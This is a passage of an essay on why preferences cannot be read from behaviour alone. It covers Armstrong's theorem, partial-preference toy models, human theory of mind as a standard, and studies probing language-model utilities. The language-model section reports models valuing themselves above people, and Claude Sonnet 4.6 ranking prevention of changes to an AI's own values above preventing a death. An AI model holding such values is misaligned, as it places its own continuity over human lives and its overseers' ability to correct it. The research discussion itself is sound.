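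De Font-Reaulx proposes his formula but reports no experiment with it. He cites many neuroscience studies to support the claim that brains compute expected values. Those studies make the instrumental structure plausible, but they do not show that one person's values form a single consistent hierarchy, which the most far-reaching inferences would require. The structure also cannot establish whether a value is positive or negative. The formula is linear, so if every intrinsic value changes sign, every other value does too. A Miriam who longs for the flu and reliably chooses whatever she values least has the same network of reasons and also gets vaccinated. De Font-Reaulx excludes this case, as Lewis and Dennett would, by assuming that people act to get what they want.

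He leaves open whether an AI should help a person smoke if that person smokes only because of a false belief that it hardly affects his health. A helper would eventually have to answer this. Rational structure shows that the person's desire rests on a mistake, but someone still has to decide whether to serve that desire or the one he would have without the mistake.

### A fact, a pattern or a stance

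If we need charity to find out what Ann wants, we can ask whether there is any fact about what she wants. Lewis thought there was. He assumed that two physically identical people could not differ in what they believed or wanted, so the physical facts settle the mental ones as far as anything does. Oesterheld took nearly the opposite view of the structures in his grids. He wrote that only the structure exists, and that an interpreter imagines its "true intentions" in order to apply Bayes' theorem.

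Dennett looked for a position between these in *Real Patterns* (1991). He proposed that a pattern in some data is real if there is a description of the data more efficient than listing all of it. The description need not be exact. If a picture of black and white bars has some random specks, "bars, with specks" is still a much shorter description than a list of every dot. In his view, beliefs and desires are patterns of this kind in people's behaviour. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) develops a related idea mathematically, with a framework for studying how a mechanical description of a system relates to a description of the same system in terms of what it believes and ought to do.

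Dennett accepted that two interpreters might ascribe substantially different beliefs to the same person, each dismissing different parts of her behaviour as noise, and that no deeper fact need make one of them right. The patterns he describes are therefore real but not unique. Someone who describes Ann as wanting exercise and being prone to tiredness has found a real pattern, and so has her brother, who interprets her differently.

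Armstrong goes further and denies that an agent's preferences are facts about the world. In *preferences as an instinctive stance*, he argues that they feel like facts because evolution gave people an instinct for ascribing preferences, and people largely agree in how they apply it to one another. The same instinct once led people to explain thunder by the anger of Thor. An angry god is easy for a human to imagine, although a program that contained one would be far longer than the equations of electromagnetism. Armstrong concludes that a superintelligent machine could know everything about human behaviour and decide, without being wrong, that humans are fully rational.

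In the discussion that followed, the reader whose objection prompted the post remained unpersuaded and compared preferences to temperature. A temperature scale can give hotter things higher numbers or lower ones, and neither kind of scale is simpler, so a machine that maximised the number might freeze everything. But hot things are still hotter than cold ones. Only the choice of scale is arbitrary, and the existence of many scales does not make temperature subjective. Similarly, he argued, a proof that many reward functions fit a person shows only that reward functions represent preferences poorly. He said that he preferred a happy life to one of agony, and that anyone who denied this would be mistaken about the world.

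Armstrong replied that a generic outside observer would not describe people as having any specific preferences in an objective sense. This did not trouble him much, since people can still use empathy and reflection to say, to some extent, what their preferences are. The difficulty was that a machine would have to be able to do this the way people do before its interpretation could agree with theirs.

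The temperature analogy is a good one. We can find out which of two bodies is hotter without choosing a scale, because heat flows from the hotter to the colder when they touch. The objection needs a similar test for preferences, and the reader suggested one. He wrote that to like something is to be in a certain emotional state, which an observer who fully understood minds could detect without fitting any reward function to behaviour. If he is right, the interpretation on which Ann hates everything she chooses is false as well as uncharitable. But the observer would have to detect the state that determines what Ann prefers, and that may not be liking. Ann may like the sofa, dislike the treadmill, and still want to have gone to the gym on both evenings.

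## What the agent's internal structure adds

To detect the state that determines what Ann prefers, an observer has to examine her internal structure. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem does not rule this out, because it concerns an observer who knows only her policy. Armstrong considered the possibility in a later post and distinguished three levels of knowledge about an agent.

### Three levels of knowledge

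Black-box knowledge is knowledge of the policy, which is what the agent outputs for every input. White-box knowledge is knowledge of the algorithm. Someone would have it if she could step through a robot's source code with every name replaced by a random string. She could see that one module calls another, but not what either is for. Structured white-box knowledge adds tags for what the modules do or mean, such as "beliefs", "preferences" and "action selector". The three levels roughly match Armstrong's earlier distinction between what an agent does, what it is and what it wants.

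Complete access to an agent at one level gives complete knowledge of that level. For example, if you can run the agent in any environment, you can work out its whole policy. Moving up a level is difficult because each level is compatible with many versions of the next.

Many algorithms produce the same policy. One program may contain a routine whose result is never used, and another may get the same results by a completely different method, as matrix mechanics and wave mechanics do in physics. Engineers face this problem in system identification, which means modeling a system from its inputs and outputs, and they usually choose whichever model suits the task. Linear regression is good enough for many rough purposes but would be a poor way to calibrate a particle detector. Armstrong thinks that simplicity also works well at this step.

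He does not think it works at the next one. In his diagram of an agent, observations feed two modules labelled "beliefs" and "preferences", which both feed an "action selector". If someone erases the labels, an observer who tries to restore them can go wrong, as an invented delivery robot illustrates. Module X holds a street map, which the robot corrects as it drives. Module Y holds a list of addresses, which changes when the office radios in a new order. Module Z picks the next turn.

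X and Y both receive observations and both feed Z, so an observer can swap the labels "beliefs" and "preferences" between them without changing the diagram. Most people would label X, the robot's map, as beliefs and Y, its list of addresses, as preferences. With the labels swapped, the robot would believe its list of addresses and want the streets to match its map.

The observer can also move the boundaries between modules. If Z, the action selector, expands to include nearly everything, X and Y only pass information along, and the result is almost exactly the indifferent planner. If Y expands instead, Z shrinks to a small routine that carries out whatever Y favours, as in the greedy interpretation. Armstrong points out that the version with the enlarged action selector is simpler than a reasonable one, because it doesn't require specifying where the three modules begin and end.

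### Requirements that exclude bad tags

A natural objection is that we should call something "preferences" only for a good reason. Armstrong replies that finding the reason is the whole difficulty. He approaches it by stating requirements, which he calls structural assumptions, that anything with a given tag must meet. These extend the idea of a normative assumption to beliefs and other parts of an agent.

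| Requirement | Excludes | Still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs and preferences both receive observations and both feed the action selector | Arbitrary tags, and divisions with a different pattern of arrows | Exchanging "beliefs" and "preferences"; an action selector that contains almost everything |
| Observations change preferences much more slowly than beliefs | Exchanging the two tags on the delivery robot; a preference module that has absorbed the map | A preference module that is empty and so never changes |
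| Specific judgements about people, such as "this behaviour shows a bias" | Interpretations that contradict the judgement | Anything the judgements do not cover |

The first row follows Armstrong's own account. For the second, he says only that the requirement reduces the number of possible taggings, and the entries apply it to the delivery robot. The robot's map changes on every street and its list of addresses changes a few times a day, so the list is the slower module. But an empty module changes more slowly than either, so this requirement alone would not rule out an interpretation in which the robot wants nothing.

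The requirement also describes only a tendency in people. Ann has believed that Paris is in France since she was a child, while her desire for lunch comes and goes every day. Armstrong allows for some exceptions like this. An ideal agent's observations would not change its preferences at all, but he keeps the arrow from observations to preferences in the diagram so that the method does not fail because of one stray neuron or a piece of memory that two modules share.

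For humans he would add many more assumptions, such as that sudden changes in preferences accompany personal crises, or that a red face and shouting indicate anger. He hopes the concept of a preference eventually becomes so detailed that only something that is clearly a preference can fit it.

People have to supply these assumptions, because observation can provide at most white-box knowledge. A complete record of the delivery robot's code would show how often each module changes, but not the rule that preferences are the things that change slowly. In machine-learning terms, the task is supervised, so someone has to provide labels. Armstrong does not know how many are needed. In his optimistic scenario, a few assumptions are enough for an algorithm to sort a brain into plausible modules, while in his pessimistic one, preferences, beliefs and biases are so entangled that even extensive examples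 would not separate them.

### Whether preferences are a part at all

One commenter on the post doubted that preferences have to be a part of the agent. An algorithm might have parameters a, b, c and d, and its preferences might be some function f(a, b, c, d) that only outside observers compute. Similarly, a car's fuel economy depends on its engine, weight and tyres, but no component contains it.

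Armstrong asked whether that wasn't just a labelled model at another level, in the onlookers' heads. Another participant added that every model is in some onlooker's head, and so is the decision about where a black box ends. When the commenter pressed the point, Armstrong agreed that preferences are a way of interpreting the robot. He thought that a programmer's labels might not be the most useful ones, but that preferences might turn out to be a natural abstraction once people worked out how to define them.

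The commenter also described a program that calculates something called "preferences" and immediately deletes it. An observer who found that variable would learn nothing about what the program pursues. An internal quantity is therefore a serious candidate for the label "preferences" only if it affects what the agent does.

A commenter raised a different objection, that the simplest description of an agent might divide it into the right modules after all. Code built from reusable parts is shorter than code full of copied passages, and marking the boundaries between parts adds little length. Armstrong answered that the division that shortens a program most is unlikely to be the one that separates preferences from everything else. The commenter's counterexample was a hockey game in which the teams switch ends for the second period. A description that separates each team's goal from its skills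 needs only the goal changed, while one that mixes them has to be rewritten.

The hockey example is good because, unlike Ann's case, it shows the observer the same skills applied to two different goals. This evidence helps distinguish the skills from the goal. It still does not exclude the negated interpretation, on which each team wants to concede and always does the opposite.

In his final reply, Armstrong said that humans find some divisions easy because they have a theory of mind, and that these divisions might not be simple for an agent without one. He conceded that they might be simple for such an agent too, and said the question deserved empirical work.

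### Building preferences from mental models

In 2019 Armstrong proposed using a person's internal structure to infer their preferences. The Future of Life Institute's podcast episode about the proposal, *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), describes it as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which the AI does most of the inference and people provide the right assumptions.

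The basic unit is a partial preference, a comparison within a person's mental model between two situations that differ in one respect. One of Armstrong's examples is "I wish I were rich rather than poor". He later widened the definition in *toy model piece 1 partial preferences revisited* because the first version could not express simple thoughts such as "the more people smile, the better the world is".

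Ann might be tired one evening and think it would be better to be at the gym than on the sofa, but stay on the sofa. Her thought is a partial preference, even though her policy would be the same without it, apart from what she would say about it. Armstrong's proposal can therefore use the presence of this thought, which Armstrong and Mindermann's observer had no reason to count. Armstrong says explicitly that counting it is a normative assumption, since we choose to define these features of mental models as preferences and "the universe does not compel us to do so".

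A person has only a few such thoughts at any moment, so the method also uses those she would have if asked a short hypothetical question. The questions have to be short because a long one could create the preference it was supposed to reveal. Each partial preference has a weight for its strength. Meta-preferences (preferences about one's own preferences, such as "I want to be more generous") then raise or lower the weights of others. The method also corrects for false beliefs. If a man wants to date someone because he wrongly thinks it would make him happy and respected, the method keeps his preferences for happiness and respect and would steer him away from the date.

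The weighted preferences have to be combined into one utility function, and simply adding them does not work. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, each with a weight of 1. The third preference is already implied by the other two, but under addition it increases the gap between A and C from 1 to 2. In *toy model piece 5 combining partial preferences*, each preference instead tries to set the gap between its two outcomes equal to its weight w, and the method chooses the utility function U that minimises

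Σ w · (w − gap in U)².

The weight appears twice because it represents both how large the gap should be and how much it matters to get the gap right. With the three preferences above, the gap between A and C is 4/3, a compromise between the 2 that the first two preferences imply and the 1 that the third specifies.

*Full toy model for preference learning* applies this rule to an imaginary robot that sorts red cubes, called rubes, and blue eggs, called bleggs. The robot was sloppily trained, so its preferences are slightly inconsistent. Its preference for a rube being in the rube bin rather than the blegg bin has a weight of 20. Its preferences for the rube bin over the floor, and for the floor over the blegg bin, each have a weight of 12. If these preferences were consistent, the first weight would be 24, the sum of the other two.

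If the floor is worth 0, the right bin x and the wrong bin −x, the quantity to minimise is

20(20 − 2x)² + 2 · 12(12 − x)²,

which gives x ≈ 10.46. The robot cares less about bleggs, with weights of 17, 9 and 9, and the same calculation gives 8.60.

The robot also has two meta-preferences. The first, with a weight of 1, is that its preferences about rubes and bleggs should mirror each other. This changes the weights to 19, 11 and 11 for rubes and 18, 10 and 10 for bleggs, and solving again gives about 9.84 and 9.22. The second, with a weight of 2, is that only preferences about bins should matter. This removes two weak preferences about the conveyor belt that brings the objects in. The removal helps because the robot never compares bleggs on the belt with bleggs elsewhere, and the method's default for such cases had given some bleggs on the belt an unjustified positive value.

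The example shows that the combining step can be carried out, and that its results depend partly on defaults someone has to choose. It shows much less about how to find the preferences. The robot's preferences are already written in English with numbers attached, and the model assumes that the words refer to what they seem to refer to. Armstrong had wanted to use a real machine-learning system but could not find one transparent enough. With Ann, most of the work would be finding the preferences, numbers and meanings that the toy model starts with.

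Extending a partial preference to new situations is also difficult. One reader of the proposal said he valued positive conscious experiences but had no way to tell whether an arbitrary physical system was having one, and could not see how standard machine learning would help. Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning could not yet do this, but he placed the problem in an earlier step, connecting the symbols in a person's head to things in the world.

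### Steiner's criticism

Charlie Steiner, who has written at length about how AI might learn human values, sympathised with the project but thought that the utility function belongs in the AI's model of the human, not in the human, where Armstrong had put it. People are collections of atoms, and they have preferences only under a particular model that leaves out most of the detail. Before inferring anything, the modeller has to decide which atoms count as part of the person, and what to do when that person says different things at different times.

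It follows that once someone has chosen a model and a method of inference, there are no further "actual preferences" to check the result against. Steiner found this liberating. He wrote that the aim had always been to make a best effort "to model humans as they want to be modeled", not to reach such preferences. Armstrong suggested a milder wording, that humans lack *consistent* preferences and the AI should look for a good approximation that covers the contradictions.

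Steiner also argued that better prediction might not help, because human values appear only at a certain level of description, above biology and below population statistics. Training a system only to predict people accurately, with enough computing power, will push it towards lower levels, where prediction is more exact. Another writer replied that knowing the lower level sounded like an advantage, and that he cared about his own biology, since he wanted his body to stay healthy. Steiner answered that "healthy" is itself a high-level word. Today, a helper that protects someone's health and one that preserves the state of each organ would do much the same things. With better technology they would act differently, because a person who wants to be healthy might be happy to become a cyborg.

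A reader of Steiner's later work objected that his arguments show only that the right description of a person is hard to find, and leave open whether one exists. This seems logically correct, but an observer who cannot tell whether she has found the right description is in much the same position as one for whom there is none. Steiner's *Goodhart* proposes that such an observer compare sets of inferred values with one another. An AI can then go wrong by modelling people, or resolving conflicts between models, in ways that go against those people's own meta-preferences. Steiner accepts that this standard is circular, because an AI would need to infer the meta-preferences too.

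### Language models as a test case

These arguments require more detail than anyone can yet read from a person's brain, but researchers can get it from a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Anyone with a copy of the model can record every number it computes while answering a question, and change any of those numbers to see what happens. This is complete white-box access in Armstrong's sense, because all the numbers are available but none are labelled with what they represent.

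Studies of the answers alone came first. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. The models had to reply "A" or "B". The experimenters put each pair in both orders, and then fitted a utility to every outcome with a mean μ and a variance σ². The predicted probability of choosing x over y is

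P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have means 1 apart and variances of 0.5 each, the model should choose the better one 84 per cent of the time.

Larger models made more decisive and more consistent choices. Mazeika and colleagues counted cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Coin tosses would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples, but in the largest models the rate was below 1 per cent. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense", and report some disturbing values, including some models' valuing of themselves above people.

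The low rate of cycles is good evidence that one ranking summarises a model's answers, but weaker evidence that the model wants what the ranking puts first. A model that always named the option it liked less would have just as few cycles, and a model that had learned to answer like a typical assistant in its training text might too.

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether the ranking stays the same when the task changes. They asked five models to choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and with no task. Each model could use up to 768 tokens (pieces of text) to reason before choosing. It compared every pair of 50 outcomes in both orders, ten times per order in each of the five conditions, for a total of 122,500 choices.

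The broad order of outcomes changed little between contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, and outcomes such as nuclear war stayed near the same rank. But 60.8 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. For the median pair of outcomes, the exchange rate (the ratio of their utilities) was 2.47 times as large in one context as in another. The monetary value of a human life varied by a factor of 1.89. When the task was a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's own values above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions tested. It did so for two regions when the task was a video script, and for none in the other contexts.

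Random noise does not explain this. In a separate experiment on one model's opinions of 15 countries, the task made a significant difference in 37 per cent of comparisons, while rewording the question did so in 10 per cent and changing the randomness of the output in 5 per cent. More capable models were no less sensitive to context. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive, and the smallest model was the least. The bare question, which earlier studies had treated as neutral, was one of the more unusual contexts.

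Trhlik and colleagues do not separate a change in what a model prefers from a change in what it infers the user expects. This is the p(R) = π problem again. An observer can say that the reward function differs between a school essay and a video script, or that it stays the same and the planner adapts the answer to the audience. The 122,500 choices fit both readings, so they do not establish whether the model is inconsistent or tactful.

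### Looking for a preference inside the model

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, studied the internal activations of two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They had each model choose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, ranging from mathematics problems to harmful requests, and fitted a utility to each task. They then trained a linear probe to predict a task's utility from a weighted sum of the model's activations just after it had read the task. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, which Gilg and colleagues call the preference vector.

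They set three conditions for calling this an evaluative representation, meaning one that represents how good something is rather than what it is like. It should predict what the model prefers, change when the preference changes, and affect what the model chooses.

The probe's predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen on tasks it had not seen. When a whole topic was missing from the training data, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87. A probe trained on a separate network that encodes only the content of a text did worse.

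For the second condition, they told Gemma to play an evil character. With Gemma's ordinary helpful persona, its probe scored harmful tasks 4.52 lower than benign ones. With the evil persona, the same probe scored them 1.15 higher. The probe on the separate network still scored harmful tasks lower, so the content of the conversation alone does not easily explain the reversal.

The third condition rules out a program that computes "preferences" and then deletes them. In 150 pairs of tasks, Gilg and colleagues added the vector to Gemma's activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. Between the strongest steering against a task and the strongest steering towards it, the probability that Gemma chose that task rose from about 0.01 to 0.99. A random vector of the same size had no effect.

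This is the best evidence so far that a network can contain something that deserves to be called "preferences", but the same intervention did not work in Qwen, although the probe was more accurate there. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports a similar gap between probing and steering for truthfulness. Directions that were good for reading whether a statement was true steered weakly, and their cosine similarity with the direction used as the standard for steering was only 0.25 to 0.46. A quantity can therefore be easy to read from a model's activations but have little influence on what the model does.

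Gilg and colleagues also found several directions at right angles to one another that all track the preferences. They claim that such a direction exists, not that it is unique, so an observer with full access to the agent's internals still has several candidate directions for one tag.

The preference vector also separates true statements from false ones, strongly in Gemma and less so in Qwen, a result that resembles Armstrong's exchange of tags. Gilg and colleagues take this as a sign that the vector generalises beyond tasks. But it might also represent something like assent, which covers both accepting a claim and accepting a task. Gilg and colleagues cite Lu and colleagues, who found a single "valence-assent axis" in another model that controls judgements of value and of truth. If beliefs and preferences share a direction, the diagram with two separate modules does not describe these models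 well.

It is also unclear whose preferences the vector represents. The evil persona's utilities have a correlation of −0.15 with the helpful assistant's, but a probe trained only on the assistant makes predictions that have a correlation of 0.24 with them. That is better than assuming the two personas agree, though it explains only about 6 per cent of the variation. In Qwen, the probe did not transfer at all between the assistant and a version trained to be a sadist. Gilg and colleagues found no sign of a single agent behind the personas with preferences of its own. They think personas are more likely than models to be things whose welfare matters, partly because that seems to require broadly consistent preferences. An interpreter who follows Lewis or Dennett has a similar reason to treat the persona as the agent, since its choices are easier to rationalise than those of the model as a whole.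 But nothing in the activations marks the persona as the right unit, so the interpreter still has to decide which outputs belong to the agent, much as Steiner asks which atoms belong to the person.

Complete access has narrowed the possible interpretations in these studies. The steering experiment makes it much harder to argue that Gemma has no internal evaluation of tasks and merely follows a table of responses. It does not affect the negated interpretation, because if the vector measured how much Gemma dislikes a task, and its action selector picked the task it disliked more, pushing along the vector would change its choices in exactly the same way.

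Access to Gemma's internals has also not separated preferences from mistakes, because the probe's training labels came from choices. Gilg and colleagues assumed that a model tends to choose what it values when they fitted the utilities, so any systematic error in Gemma's choices would appear in the vector as a preference. If someone trained a probe on Ann's brain in the same way, every tired evening on the sofa would count as evidence that she values the sofa, as her brother believes. Training the probe on her thoughts about where she would rather be might give the intended interpretation instead. Both probes could be accurate, so someone would still have to decide which one measured what she wants.

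## Human judgement as the standard

People make judgements of this kind about one another every day. They notice that a colleague who says he is fine is upset, or that a friend ordering a fifth drink will regret it in the morning. Other people usually agree with these judgements, and the friend often does too. Armstrong thinks this agreement offers a way around his theorem. If people already have a method for interpreting one another, a machine could copy it instead of looking for a better one.

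### A shared theory of mind

Armstrong's *Humans interpreting humans* starts from three statements he expects most people to accept. Somebody who turns red, shouts at you and punches you in the face is probably angry with you. Drunk people are less rational about long-term plans. A person close to you who tells you an intimate secret probably trusts you. Each statement attributes an attitude or a degree of rationality to someone based on what they do. Armstrong's theorem implies that behaviour alone cannot support any of these statements.

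Armstrong's explanation is that natural selection tends to reuse existing mechanisms. Humans have a theory of mind, the capacity to ascribe beliefs, desires and errors to one another. They all use much the same mental machinery for this, and they use much of it to assess themselves too. A woman, her friend and a stranger therefore tend to agree about what she wants. He adds the normative assumption that if H and G are both human, G's model of H's preferences and rationality is informative about H's preferences and rationality.

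Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that Ann wants to exercise on her tired evenings and that she wants to rest. Watching more evenings would not change this. But if the observer assumes that friends judge such things correctly 80 per cent of the time, one friend's opinion that Ann wants to exercise raises the probability to 80 per cent. Three friends who agree raise it to 0.8³/(0.8³ + 0.2³), or 98 per cent, provided that they make their mistakes independently. If Armstrong is right about the shared machinery, they probably don't, and if they always make the same mistakes, three opinions are no better evidence than one. The assumption that friends are right 80 per cent of the time is normative because nobody can check it against Ann's behaviour.

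The assumption applies only to humans, and Armstrong shows why this matters in *Figuring out what Alice wants*. He returns to Alice, the poker player who called Bob's bet either for the money or to charm him by losing. People had pointed out that anyone could soon tell which by watching how she responds to Bob's flirting or what she does after glimpsing his cards. Armstrong replies that they could tell only because they model her as a human. Another possible Alice wants Bob but ignores his flirting, talks to her friends only about her winnings, and acts in every situation as if she wanted the money. Nobody considers this Alice because no human in love behaves like that. Armstrong therefore calls the problem of learning values "impossible in theory, but doable in practice".

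Natural selection may explain why people agree about one another's preferences, but it gives little reason to think they are right. An ancestor who could anticipate a rival's next move had an advantage, but opposite interpretations of the rival predict the same moves. Armstrong does not need people to be right in that sense, because he denies that preferences are facts about the world. He defines human values partly by people's models of one another's values, which do exist in the world.

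A reader objected that a machine built on this definition would copy people's errors. Suppose he now thinks a friend has values X, but would conclude after long reflection that she has values Y. A machine that learns how he models her today will arrive at X. A more basic difficulty raised in the discussion is that a person's method of inferring preferences is just as unlabelled in the brain as the preferences themselves. Armstrong conceded that extracting the method is no easier, but thought both tasks were possible for an observer who can look inside the brain. The reply was that a brain also contains models of other people, including their likes and dislikes, and the observer would have to know which preferences belong to the brain's owner.

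### Anchoring and taste

*Three anchorings* compares three details that each change the price people will pay for chocolate. Through anchoring, people offer more if they have just thought about a high number. They also offer less to a very rude vendor than to a normally polite one, and more for delicious chocolate than for disgusting chocolate. Armstrong expects almost everyone to call the effect of the number a bias and the effect of the flavour a preference, and to disagree about the rudeness.

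His model in *Anchoring vs taste* suggests what the difference might consist of. An agent H watches a film scene and then says how much it would pay for a bar of chocolate. In one version, someone in the scene spins a wheel to get a price for the bar, either £0.01 or £100. H offers £1 after the low number and £3 after the high one. In the other, someone eats the bar, and H can see whether it contains nuts. H offers £1 if it doesn't and £3 if it does. The wheel and the nuts have the same effect on the price, so we cannot tell from the offers that one effect is a bias and the other a preference.

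H has two internal parts, a modeller and an assessor, and both receive the scene and the question. The modeller selects the key variables, sends them to the assessor, receives a price and announces it. After the wheel scene, the modeller sends only the question of what a bar of chocolate is worth. But the assessor has also seen the wheel, and the number changes the price it returns. After the eating scene, the modeller sends the question and whether the bar contains nuts.

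Another agent, H′, makes all the same offers, but its modeller passes on the number from the wheel and leaves out the nuts. To interpret the two agents, Armstrong adds an assumption, α, that key variables the modeller does not pass on are irrelevant to the agent's reward function.

| Agent | Sent after the wheel | Sent after the eating scene | Effect of the wheel, given α | Effect of nuts, given α |
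|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | Question only | Question and nuts | Bias | Probably a preference |
| H′ | Question and number | Question only | Probably a preference | Bias |

Armstrong accepts the result for H′, even though it seems strange, but would not call H′ human. People using their ordinary theory of mind would interpret H correctly and H′ incorrectly, because H′ does not work the way they do.

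The model shows that a single assumption can separate two agents that behave identically. But the internal messages do not establish α. Assuming instead that a modeller passes on only distractions would reverse every entry in the last two columns. α also seems too crude as a rule for real people. A woman may prefer one café to another because of its light without noticing the light, and α would classify the light's influence as a bias. A roulette player who bets on black because red has come up five times takes the earlier spins into account because of a mistaken belief about his chances, not because he values them. Armstrong allows for cases like the roulette player's by saying only that a variable the modeller passes on is "likely" to reflect a preference.

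Many researchers make such assumptions without stating them. For example, they may treat an agent as almost rational when it has few possible actions but not when it has many, because the results then look more human. Armstrong does not object to this, provided that the researchers recognise they are projecting their own view of human rationality onto the agent. This differs from adjusting the settings of an image-recognition program, where they can check the results against correct labels.

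### A short rule for extracting long preferences

Even if human preferences are extremely complex, the assumption needed to identify them may be simple. Armstrong gives the example of a rule that searches an agent's code for two objects. The first takes a history and returns a number. The second takes the first object and a history and returns an action. If the rule finds both, and the agent chooses all its actions by running the second object on the first, the rule returns the first object as the agent's reward function. Otherwise, it returns zero.

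The rule might take a few thousand bits to write down, while the reward function it finds takes many millions. In the same way, "copy out chapter three" is a short instruction however long the chapter is. If C is the agent's code and l(α) is the length of the rule, then for any agent on which the rule succeeds,

K(R | C) ≤ l(α) + a small constant.

Nearly all the information in R comes from the code. This is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture that a reasonable interpretation contains much more information than the policy, because the code contains facts that the policy lacks, such as which variables H's modeller passes on.

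No rule can check every possible program in this way, and this rule would return zero for a human brain. Armstrong is looking for a longer rule that works on humans. It could rely on any number of facts about humans, since its results for other agents do not matter.

Even this simple rule needs a normative assumption. For the heating controller that minimises its stored fuel costs, the rule will wrongly return fuel costs as the controller's preference. One extra line, requiring the second object to favour actions with high numbers, corrects the error. A person has to supply this line, because the code does not show that high numbers are good.

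### How much people disagree

The proposal depends on human judgements being reasonably consistent, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite several studies in which they were not. In *Culture and the development of everyday social explanation* (1984), Joan Miller compared how Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour and found systematic differences. She attributed these to different cultural conceptions of the person rather than to differences in experience or information. The study is only indirect evidence about judgements of bias, because people can explain an act differently and still agree on whether it was a mistake.

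Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested judgements of rationality more directly in *Who accepts Savage's axiom?* (1974). They used the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes a version discussed by the statistician Leonard Savage, in which a draw from 100 numbered tickets determines the prize.

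| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Many people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2, and gamble 4 to gamble 3. This violates expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. If u is the utility of a prize, preferring gamble 1 to gamble 2 implies that

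0.11 u($500,000) > 0.10 u($2,500,000) + 0.01 u($0),

while preferring gamble 4 to gamble 3 implies the reverse. The theory does not specify which preference to give up.

Slovic and Tversky found that people disagreed about which answers were rational. When Slovic and Tversky argued for one of the answers, some participants changed their minds. Savage had a similar experience. He first chose gambles 1 and 4, although his own axioms forbid the combination. He then set out the prizes by ticket, as in the table, and saw that tickets 12–100 make no difference to either choice. This reassured him that his axioms were right, but he admitted he still felt drawn to his original answers.

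People are also inconsistent about their own values. Armstrong and Mindermann cite Howard Schuman and Jacob Ludwig's *The norm of even-handedness in surveys as in life* (1983) as evidence that something as trivial as question order can change people's answers. They add that people are partly blind to their own biases and that psychologists discovered many biases only recently, which suggests that people ordinarily have a limited understanding of irrationality.

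This variation supports their claim that an interpretation contains information about the interpreter, but it weakens the proposal less than it might seem to. The Allais paradox is a famously hard case, and nearly everyone could still agree about drunkenness or anchoring while disagreeing about it. These findings do not show how common agreement is overall, and Armstrong's claim that it is very common rests mainly on everyday experience. Still, people are most likely to disagree about cases like the rude vendor or Ann's tired evenings, where a helper would most need guidance.

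Changing one's mind after hearing an argument may be an improvement rather than an inconsistency. Savage thought that reflection had corrected his mistake. But a machine that learns from human judgement would have to follow either his first answers or his later ones, and people who disagree about the paradox will disagree about which it should follow.

### Asking people what they want

An obvious way to settle such disputes is to ask the person concerned. The theorem still applies, because statements are a form of behaviour, but asking may allow weaker assumptions. Sammy Martin, commenting on Armstrong's *Learning human preferences* (2020), proposed comparing what people do with what they approve of. Their preferences are the same in both cases, but some biases affect their actions more than their approval. For example, people are more impatient in their choices than in their stated preferences,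 and racial bias may influence someone's actions even though they disapprove of it. Any difference between actions and approval is therefore a possible sign of bias.

This would be useful evidence, but a difference between the two sources does not show which of them is biased. A man who praises opera and watches football every night may lack the discipline to pursue what he values, or he may only want to seem cultured. Martin accepted that people would still have to supply some information about what counts as a bias, and he thought that experiments could show how much the comparison reduces the amount needed.

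Armstrong illustrates the problem with a story about an intelligent alien who studies humans. She notices that what they say depends on whether they are in public or private, and whether they are emotional or calm. In her own species, public and emotional statements are the authentic ones, and she assumes the same is true of humans. She finds plenty of support for this. Humans write about the authenticity of strong emotion. They also praise powerful people in public and mock them in private, but they treat those people with great deference, so their actions match the praise.

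If someone takes the alien aside and calmly explains her mistake, she discounts the explanation because it is calm and private. She may even agree politely, but polite agreement means nothing to her. The humans could try announcing the correction publicly and with great emotion, but other humans would contradict them, and the performance would seem contrived. The alien would then add to her theory that public emotion is inauthentic if people have planned it calmly in private. This addition is true, but it makes her mistake even harder to correct.

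One reader was not sure that the alien was mistaken, since people sometimes use strong emotion to express what they would otherwise hold back. Another suggested that an observer should ignore what a species says and study how it spends scarce energy. Armstrong replied that an alien using this method might conclude that humans do not want to be rich, because they ignore so many profit opportunities that are obvious to her. To avoid this conclusion, she would have to distinguish between not noticing an opportunity, not caring about it and being unable to pursue it, and each distinction requires another assumption about human minds.

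The story is invented, so it cannot show how difficult the problem is. The alien goes wrong because she starts with one false assumption, and the right one might have prevented this. Armstrong uses her to warn that a machine may need stronger assumptions than expected to interpret people correctly.

### Two scenarios for learning human judgement

Armstrong's optimistic and pessimistic scenarios in *Learning human preferences* both concern what a machine could learn from human writing. In both, people first give the machine a small set of labelled examples, D, such as "this case of anchoring is a bias" and "people are at least weakly rational". The machine also has a vast amount of other material, D′, including psychology papers, encyclopaedias and novels.

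The material in D′ is of little use by itself, because the machine can treat it all as speech acts, things people said for some purpose, without taking any of it as true. A psychology paper on anchoring is then only evidence that its author wrote it. In the optimistic scenario, the examples in D teach the machine roughly what a preference is, which lets it read D′ as people do. It learns to recognise lies, exaggerations and metaphors, and a few examples let it use nearly everything humans have written about themselves.

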